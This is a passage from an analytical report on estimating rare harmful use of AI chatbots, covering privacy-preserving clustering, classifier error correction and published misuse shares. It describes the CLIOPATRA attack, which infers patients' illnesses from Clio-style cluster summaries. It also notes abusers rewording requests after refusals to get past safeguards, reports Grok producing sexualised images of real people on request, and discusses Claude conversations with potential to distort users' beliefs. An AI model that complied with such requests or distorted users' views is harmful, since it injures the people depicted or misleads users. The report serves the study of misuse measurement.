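Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their descriptions separately. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that human judges might rate Urania's descriptions less favorably than the models did.

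They also tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but the test had only 200 runs, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

A mathematical guarantee is also worth little if the company doesn't run the program it describes. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), another Google design, puts both the language model and the noisy counting inside a trusted execution environment. This is sealed hardware that shields data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Outsiders can check for privacy violations without the company's cooperation. That would reduce the need to trust a company's privacy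 claims, but it would not restore the detail that the noise removes or correct a model's mistaken labels.

### Attacks and audits

Clio's layers have no such guarantee, so evidence of their strength has to come from testing. The most damaging test so far is *CLIOPATRA*, which first appeared in March 2026. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness.

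When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attack succeeded for 39% of the patients. A language model that guessed from the same facts, without seeing Clio's output, was right for 22%. When the attacker knew more symptoms, the success rate rose to nearly 100% on a copy that ran on Qwen models, but not on the one that ran on Claude.

A more cautious version of the attack answered only when its confidence was high. With five known symptoms and Claude models, it answered for 26% of the patients when the dataset had 1,000 conversations and for 2% when it had 100,000, and every answer was correct. Large samples therefore protect most people, and counting rare harms requires large samples anyway. But even 2% is a serious failure for the people concerned. Clio's final audit flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed an illness, although Tamkin and colleagues had measured its accuracy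 at 98% on their own examples.

Urania resisted the same attack better than Clio did, even with ε = 25, which in theory is very weak privacy. On Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct against Urania, compared with 100% against Clio.

Mehta (2026) tested a cruder kind of leak in *CanaryBench*. Mehta planted traceable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations, then clustered the conversations and published summaries that quoted users directly. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Clio's prompts ask for descriptions without private details, so this result is better evidence about systems that lack such precautions than about Clio.

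A minimum cluster size of 25 and automatic redaction reduced the leaks to zero, but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so the minimum removed many topics but few conversations. Mehta did not test the two defences separately. Because the redaction targeted strings like the planted ones, it might have stopped the leaks on its own, without losing any clusters.

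A 2026 audit also provides evidence for layered protection. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, using $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic still plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes "substantially" in response, which will make rare patterns harder to see.

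*CLIOPATRA* replies that the audit does not rule out its attack. When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk but questioned whether such an attacker was realistic. Soon after the attack became public, the privacy consultant Ted wrote in *Research highlight* that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic did not seem to be sharing the data. That argument weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic published the clusters from its work with outside researchers.

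### Which patterns survive

Strong privacy protection preserves patterns that are common and involve many people. The table compares four invented patterns, each in a set of a million conversations. The second column assumes that Clio sorts every conversation correctly and drops clusters with fewer than 20 conversations or accounts. In the third column, the company asks one yes-or-no question about harm, counts each person once and adds noise with ε = 0.1.

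| Harmful pattern | Published clusters | Published count of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people ask for help with the same scam | One cluster of 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 |
| 500 people work on 100 different schemes, five on each | Nothing | 470 to 530 |
| 12 people ask how to make the same poison | Nothing | −18 to 42 |
| One person makes 5,000 requests for spam | Nothing | −29 to 31 |

Both methods leave the scam in the results but remove the 12 would-be poisoners and the spammer, however dangerous or prolific they are. Only the company's safety staff could see them. Weaker noise (ε = 1) would restore the poisoners, with a reported count of 9 to 15, but not the spammer.

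The count still includes the 500 people with different schemes, even though they don't appear in the clusters. So a company can publish a fairly precise share for scattered harms while giving its users strong privacy, if it asks about harm directly and can label the conversations correctly. The public would learn how many people were involved, but not what the 100 schemes were.

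## Estimating a rare share from a sample and a classifier

A count of harmful conversations is only as accurate as its labels. When harm is rare, people have to check a great many conversations to correct for a classifier's mistakes.

### What the errors do to a small share

A classifier flags some harmful conversations correctly and some harmless ones by mistake. The measured share, meaning the fraction of all conversations that it flags, is the sum of the two:

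measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a true share of 0.1%. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 900 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured share would be 1,899 in a million, or 0.19%, nearly twice the true share, and slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

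The same classifier does well when harm is common and badly when it is rare:

| True share | Measured share | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |

At a true share of about 1%, the missed conversations and the false alarms cancel out. Below that, the false alarms outnumber the missed conversations, and the measured share can't fall below 0.1% however little harm there is.

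For rare harms, the false positive rate therefore matters much more than recall. With a true share of 0.1%, cutting recall from 90% to 50% lowers the measured share only from 0.19% to 0.15%, while doubling the false positive rate raises it from 0.19% to 0.29%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rates to explain why Pinterest tunes its labelling mainly to avoid false positives.

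False alarms also make relative increases in the true share look smaller. If the true share doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured share would rise from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of less than 50%.

### Correcting the measured share

Solving the formula for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

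In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), which gives back the true 0.1%.

Correcting for a classifier's errors can change an estimate substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. After the researchers used human checks to adjust for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

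The correction is much less stable, though, for something that occurs once in 1,000 conversations than for substance misuse, which is fairly common in police logs. Suppose staff check 2,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged two. The best estimate of the false positive rate is 0.1%, but its 95% interval is about 0.01% to 0.36%.

| False positive rate | Corrected share |
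|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.36% | −0.19%, so zero in practice |

After all that reading, the company knows only that the share is between zero and about 0.2%. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its figures on rare conversations.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to combine all the sources of uncertainty when a language model does the labelling. Write θ for the true share, p for the measured share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. If the classifier labels n conversations, and people check m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones to estimate its error rates, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

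[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

The first term is close to zero when the classifier labels millions of conversations. When θ is 0.1%, the third term is also tiny, because θ² is one in a million. That leaves the middle term, which shrinks only as people check more harmless conversations.

If the true share is 0.1%, staff would have to check about 120,000 harmless conversations to get the corrected estimate to within 0.02 percentage points. They could get the same precision without a classifier by reading about 96,000 random conversations and counting the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected model judge works better than human counting. With a true share of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be below about 0.07%.

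### Using the human checks better

Reading only flagged conversations is a way to deal with false positives that takes less work. If staff read 200 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and judge 95 of them harmful, about 47.5% of the flags are right. Multiplying this by the measured share of 0.19% gives 0.09%, with an interval of about 0.08% to 0.10%. This interval is much narrower than the one from reading 2,000 harmless conversations, and it takes a tenth of the reading.

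*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a related approach to find pregnancy and harm to the fetus in police crash reports. The researchers warn that when only about one report in 1,000 is a true case, "the corrected count becomes meaningless" unless the classifier makes almost no false positives. They therefore apply the correction only to reports selected by a first filter. About 78% of those are true cases, so the calculation is stable.

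Neither approach counts the cases that the classifier or filter missed. In the example, the 0.09% covers only the harm that the classifier caught, so the analyst still has to divide it by recall to get the true share. That share is 0.1% if recall is 90%, 0.18% if recall is 50%, and 0.45% if recall is 20%.

Recall is hard to measure because missed conversations are so rare among those the classifier did not flag. Here, the classifier missed 100 of the 998,101 conversations it left unflagged, so a random sample of 2,000 of them would probably contain none. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for violations in records of AI agents taking tests. The researchers sampled flagged transcripts more heavily but still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of recall had wide intervals.

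Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample that people have checked. The analyst measures how much the classifier overcounts in that sample and subtracts that amount from the classifier's share for all traffic. A refined version also adjusts how much weight the classifier gets. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. By their formulas, the refined version would reduce the 96,000 human checks in the example to about 55,000, though people would still have to read many private conversations.

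Prediction-powered inference needs a checked sample with the same mix of harmful and harmless conversations as the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix differs, as long as the classifier's recall and false positive rate are the same in both.

A classifier's error rates often change when it judges a different model's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one model to judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Recall minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. In simulations of a weak judge, correcting a comparison of two models with error rates measured on only one of them could give a worse result than no correction. A company that releases a new chatbot should therefore not assume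 that its classifier's old error rates still apply.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows these problems in real data. It is an audit by Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, and it concerns risk to the user, not misuse. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An automated judge had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594. Its recall was therefore 100%, but with only six cases the confidence interval extends down to 54%. Its false positive rate was 0.8%, nearly as large as the 1% share being measured.

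The same judge flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations from December 2025. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers this share from 2.2% to 1.4%, but uncertainty about the false positive rate alone means the corrected share could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.95%. The clinicians' count of six in 600 has an interval of 0.4% to 2.2%, so using the judge to label thousands more conversations added very little precision.

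### A count of zero is not a share of zero

If a share θ of conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no harmful ones is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when θ is 3 in 100,000 and n is 100,000. Finding none in a sample of 100,000 therefore rules out a share above about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, assuming that the classifier misses nothing. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 harmful ones every day.

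If the classifier's recall is only 20%, the limit rises to 15 in 100,000, and if recall could be zero, there is no limit.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects in the agent's service, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useless here, because subtracting any false positive rate from a measured share of zero gives zero or less.

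The language model that judged a set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so these notes did not count and the gate recorded zero failures. The conversations also came from a test generator that favoured difficult cases, so the defect rate is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary customers.

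The choice of denominator also matters when a sample contains no failures. Clinicians read 600 conversations with the chatbot Ash and found none in which it failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that such failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations called for crisis resources, and finding no failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among people at risk. Their wider audit of 20,000 conversations found three about self-harm in which Ash offered none.

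### Sampling suspicious items more often

Reviewers who read a random sample spend nearly all their effort on harmless material. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes YouTube's method, estimates that keeping the error within 20% requires about 100 harmful items in the sample. The solution is to sample suspicious items more often than others, then give each of them less weight in the total.

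Pinterest does this every day to estimate the fraction of views that go to content violating its policies. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score. The system then calculates:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

draw probability = weight / sum of all weights

The small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model labels the sampled items 1 if they break the policy and 0 if they don't. The risk score decides only which items the model labels, never what the label is. The estimated share is then:

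sum of (views × label / draw probability) / sum of (views / draw probability)

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. Dividing by each item's draw probability corrects for the unequal chances of selection, because an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much.

Suppose a company applies this method to 100,000 conversations, counting each as one view, and 100 of them are harmful. Its risk score marks 2,000 as suspicious, including 80 of the harmful ones. Each conversation it marked is 49 times as likely to enter the sample as one it didn't mark, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 1,000 from each group.

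| Group | All | Sampled | Each stands for | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

Without reweighting, the estimated share would be 40 in 2,000, or 2%. The reweighted estimate is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%, close to the true 0.1%. A purely random sample of 2,000 would have contained about two harmful conversations.

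The missing 0.02% is in the ordinary group, where a sample of 1,000 usually contains no harmful conversations. About one sample in five contains at least one. Each one counts as 98 conversations, which raises the estimate to about 0.18% or more. Over many samples the estimates average out to 0.1%, but any single estimate is likely to be somewhat low or much too high.

Pinterest calculates a 95% interval from how much the reweighted values vary within the sample. Liu warns that such intervals are too narrow when a low-risk group happens to contain few harmful items. In the example, even if none of the 1,000 sampled ordinary conversations is harmful, the share in that group could still be 0.3%, which would add nearly 300 harmful conversations to the estimate of 80.

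Favouring suspicious items too strongly makes this worse. Liu's formula sets each group's sampling rate in proportion to the square root of its fraction of harmful items. That fraction is 196 times higher among the suspicious conversations, so they would be sampled at 14 times the rate of the others, not 49 times. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk scores to the fourth power. A fifth of the sample then broke the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with the original scores because a few heavily weighted items dominated the result.

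With sensible settings, the method's samples at Pinterest contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted only by views. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of a policy's usual level. It keeps the actual shares confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

Reweighting corrects for how items were chosen but not for wrong labels. Pinterest normally leaves labelling errors uncorrected and monitors them with human checks. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels gets close to the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the earlier example, with a measured share of 0.19%, the false positive threshold would be about 0.019%. Staff would have to check about 16,000 harmless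 items and find no false positives to be confident that the rate is below that threshold.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company is also using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that the results will appear in its next reports.

### What changes for AI conversations

An AI company could use the same sampling scheme, with a safety classifier or something like Clio's concern scores as the risk score. It would have to replace views with the unit it wants to count. To find coordinated abuse, it would have to sample accounts and examine their conversations together.

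Conversations are harder to label correctly than images at Pinterest. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image breaks a policy by looking at it, but the text of a conversation may not reveal the user's intention. Even after human checks, the estimate is the share of conversations that look harmful to a careful reader, or that break a written rule.

Careful readers also miss positive cases, and Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe a well-known bias that makes people more likely to overlook such cases when they are rare. They suggest mixing more positives into the practice examples on which labellers get feedback. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, but only eight conversations were flagged by both.

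Abusers can also adapt by rewording a request within seconds after Claude or ChatGPT refuses it, and those who learn which wording gets through will have lower risk scores. Suppose that 60 of the 80 harmful conversations in the suspicious group move to the ordinary group. The true share is still 0.1%, but a sample of the same size will now contain about ten harmful conversations from the suspicious group and, nearly half the time, none from the ordinary group. When it contains none from the ordinary group, the estimate falls from 0.08% to 0.02%, and the company may believe that its safeguards have worked.

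Liu anticipated this problem at YouTube and recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample purely at random. Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become much less accurate, and their estimates stayed right on average while the intervals widened by 63%. In their simulation, though, about 0.5% of items broke the policy and each sample contained 10,000 items. With rarer harms or smaller samples, a single estimate could be far off even if the method is right on average.

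### Checking a classifier without reading chats

All these corrections need human-checked examples, preferably from the traffic the company wants to measure. Pinterest draws its human checks from the same weighted sample as its labels, so the error rates apply to what its users see. An AI company that did this would have to let staff read private conversations. Estimating a false positive rate is especially intrusive, because it means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

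One way around this is to use only conversations from people who have agreed to share their data for research, as Stamatis and colleagues did. They acknowledge that these users may differ from the rest. The difference would probably be large for misuse, since fraudsters have little reason to volunteer.

Akpinar and colleagues propose validating classifiers on synthetic conversations and existing collections of real ones, so that nobody has to routinely read a company's traffic. They warn that a classifier's calibration, meaning how well its scores match real probabilities, "should not be assumed to transfer unchanged" to the company's traffic.

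Their own results support the warning. When their simplest detector flagged a reply, it was right about 76% of the time in the synthetic test set but only about 38% of the time in real conversations from Replika, a companion chatbot. The 38% figure is uncertain because it comes from a small sample. Flags are also wrong more often where the behaviour is rarer.

The conversations also clearly differed in style. A language-model judge flagged 27% of the Replika replies for claiming to have a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play actions between asterisks, and the researchers had excluded role-play requests from their synthetic data. They could not tell whether the judge was correctly identifying such claims or misclassifying fiction.

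*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found other differences between synthetic conversations and real counselling transcripts. The synthetic ones mentioned depression and other conditions more often, contained fewer details about people's lives, and had fewer emotional swings. A classifier that looks for signs of distress may therefore have higher recall on synthetic conversations than on real ones, where the signs are less obvious. Similarly, Anthropic's outside researchers found that questions that had worked on public chats gave misleading categories on Claude traffic.

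For a rare harm, the corrected share can be badly wrong even if the false positive rate differs only slightly between synthetic and real conversations. Suppose that the true share is 0.1%, recall is 90%, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless synthetic conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless real ones, the corrected share will be 0.21%, about twice the true share. If it wrongly flags only 0.05% of them, the corrected share will be 0.04%, less than half the true share. The company could not detect either error from the synthetic tests alone.

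## The shares that have been published and why they differ

The table below compares published shares of harmful or worrying AI use, which range from 0.01% to 65%. The figures measure different things on different products, and some are based only on what users had made public. Sampling error explains almost none of the range, because most of the samples are large.

Two sources come from AI companies and concern risks to the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

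Two more published shares come from firms that sell safety or security software. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports data from Securly, which sells web filtering and monitoring to schools. *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models* (Aharon, 2025) describes what the security company Knostic found in chats that people had posted online.

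The remaining sources count sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X in early 2026. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) appeared on 5 January. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports one estimate by the New York Times and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers February and March.

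| Source | Product and period | Unit and sample | What counts | Labelled by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, one week, published October 2025 | Weekly users, sample size unpublished | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI's detection system | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Same | Messages, sample size unpublished | Same | Same | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Same | Weekly users, sample size unpublished | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Same | 0.15% |
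| Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.076% |
| Klein, on Securly | AI tools on school technology, 1 December 2025 to 20 February 2026 | Nearly 1.2 million interactions | Problematic use, including cheating | Securly's software | About 20% |
| Klein, on Securly | Same | Same | Signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm | Same | About 2% |
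| Aharon | Chats shared publicly, published 2025 | 13,455 conversations | Sensitive or rule-breaking content | Knostic's software, with some human checks | 0.94% |
| Conger and colleagues | Grok on X, 1–7 January 2026 | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models, with some human checks | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Grok on X, published 5 January 2026 | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | AI Forensics, with Google's Gemini for ages | 53% |
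| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in Conger and colleagues | Grok on X, 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | AI-assisted analysis | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Grok on X, 19 February to 27 March 2026 | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | A request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | Qwen3.5, an open model, then one person | 3.05% |

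### The missing figure

Only the Grok figures are specifically about misuse against others. The OpenAI and Claude figures concern risk to the user, and the Securly and Knostic figures mix the two.

No major AI company appears to have published the overall share of its chatbot's use that is misuse. The closest figure is Anthropic's October 2026 estimate that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, which covers one narrow subject. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but this is a count rather than a share of use. OpenAI has compared how often people use ChatGPT to spot scams and to run them, but that ratio doesn't show what share of all use either makes up.

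The Claude study can't fill the gap because it deliberately excludes misuse. Before the main rating, a smaller model removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI should not empower such users.

### Where the line falls

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. For beliefs, a reply that leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected is a mild case, and one that tells the user they are right about a government plot is severe. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" is a mild case, and one who hands over many decisions in several parts of life is severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

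| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases in the last row make up about 0.017% of conversations. With the same week of data and the same ratings, including mild and moderate cases raises the share to about 3%, roughly 180 times as much.

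It is also hard to know how well Claude told neighbouring levels apart. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. If Claude had rated one moderate case in 20 as severe, about a quarter of the severe share for beliefs would be misrated moderate cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

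The ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone, and signs that it had actually done so were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

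OpenAI's estimates measure signs of distress, not misuse, and they count people regardless of how ChatGPT replied. The company reports that undesirable replies in its three areas of concern fell by 65% to 80% after an update, but it doesn't say how common they were before, so outsiders can't work out how often ChatGPT still answers badly.

Securly's figure of one in five is high mainly because it includes cheating. School districts can set rules for pupils' use of AI, and the tools then "deflect" requests that break those rules, for example by explaining a topic instead of completing the assignment. Attempts to have AI do schoolwork accounted for 95% of deflected requests. Games made up 2%, and sexual content and firearms a little under 1% each. If about a fifth of all interactions are deflected, then deflected requests unrelated to schoolwork are about 1% of all interactions. Adding the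 red flags for violence, cyberbullying and self-harm brings the total to about 3% at most.

Even the 2% for red flags is uncertain. Klein reports no error rates for Securly's software, and a false positive rate of 1% would account for about half of the flags. Securly flagged only 0.4% of pupils' internet searches as potentially unsafe. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the difference, but that the company had spent many years refining its detection for searches and had only just started on AI. Securly also has a commercial reason to publicise a high figure, because it sells monitoring.

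Knostic's 0.94%, about 126 conversations, includes many that most people would call harmless. Its software found 49 conversations with violent content, but the vast majority were about history, such as the world wars, or science. Many of the 32 conversations on illegal activity were theoretical, including questions about which countries allow which drugs.

*ShareChat* is also a collection of chats that users chose to share, but the percentage of its conversations with toxic text from the user was at least seven times Knostic's figure. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since detectors of toxic language can flag swearing and insults that don't fit any of Knostic's risk categories.

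### Users, messages and conversations

In OpenAI's data, the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, presumably because most messages from people in a crisis are about other things. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, the two shares imply about three flagged messages for each flagged user. For unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages.

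OpenAI's suicide figures for users and messages use different definitions, so their ratio is a poor guide to how many messages each person sends. The user figure, 0.15%, is the share of users who showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The message figure, 0.05%, is the share of messages containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The Grok data from February and March give three quite different shares for the same 1,526 confirmed cases:

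| Counted out of | Harmful | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Grok conversations collected | 1,526 | 2,039,067 | 0.07% |
| Conversations with an image that could be analysed | 1,526 | 50,041 | 3.05% |
| People who asked for images | 839 | About 20,000 | 4.2% |

The first row suits someone who wants to know how much of Grok's public activity is abuse of this kind. The share in that row is a minimum, because Fontana and colleagues looked for abuse only where Grok had generated an image. The second row is better for judging the safeguards on Grok's image tool. The third gives an idea of how many people a policy of suspending abusers would affect.

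A few users were responsible for much of the abuse. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. Removing those nine would have cut the share of conversations that were abusive from 3.05% to about 2.4%, but left the share of users with a case at about 4.2%.

### Grok in January and in March

At the end of December 2025, users began sending Grok large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

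The three January estimates of 41%, 53% and 65% are closer than they look because they counted different things. The Times's 41% included only women. AI Forensics's 53% included anyone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which would be about 43% of all images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% included men, women and children, and its definition covered sexual positions, revealing clothing such as swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual. The sampling error on that 65% is less than one percentage point.

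None of these three percentages is a share of images made without consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. If an adult asked Grok for a picture of herself in a bikini, that picture would count. A count of outputs is still useful for assessing how much sexualised material an AI puts on a public network.

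The Center's estimate for children is less precise because it is based on far fewer images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children among the 20,000 it sampled and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it.

X restricted Grok's image creation before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data in February. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, and the following week it said that nobody could prompt Grok's account on X for images of real people in revealing clothing. The 3.05% therefore partly reflects these restrictions.

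The March figure also uses a much stricter definition, counting only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured gives 2.94%. None of the studies applied the strict definition to January's images or the loose one to March's, so the fall from 65% to 3% can't be credited to X's restrictions alone, though they probably explain some of it.

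The strict figure could be somewhat low. Fontana and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 had a recall of about 98%, based on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. Unflagged conversations were far more common in the full data, which had 47,398 of them. If one in 100 of those was a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, raising the share to about 4%.

Deleted material can also seriously distort the count. The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that only 29% of the sexualised images of children that the Center had found were still accessible on 15 January, so anyone who started collecting that day would have missed most of them.

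Outsiders could count Grok's images only because Grok posts them publicly on X. Conger and colleagues reported that X's January restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

### Who and what ends up in the sample

A product's share depends heavily on what people use it for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. If half of another service's conversations were about relationships and lifestyle, those alone would give it a share of about 4%, even if its model behaved like Claude. A companion chatbot could therefore have a much higher share than Claude without a worse model.

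People who publish their chats are an even more unusual group. About 80% of Knostic's conversations were about learning and education, and only 4% were about programming and advanced technology. Aharon suggests that people censor what they share to look intelligent and responsible, and that the more troubling conversations stay private. If users were a tenth as likely to share a harmful chat as a harmless one, a true harmful share of 8.7% would appear as 0.94% among shared chats. Nobody knows the real sharing rates, so we can't infer from the 99.06% of shared chats without violations that private use is equally clean. For the same reason, Knostic's finding of only one attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules doesn't show that such attempts are as rare in private use.

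Selection also makes the trend in the Claude study hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

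A change in what people rate could produce such a rise by itself. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 20 that could distort the user's beliefs and 500 that are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the same 20 conversations become 3.3% of the total instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues name this as one possible explanation. Another is that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

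People brought more personal topics to Claude, but that alone doesn't explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Small shares of very many people

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. At that size, OpenAI's 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its 0.15% is about 1.2 million with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so the two numbers can't be added.

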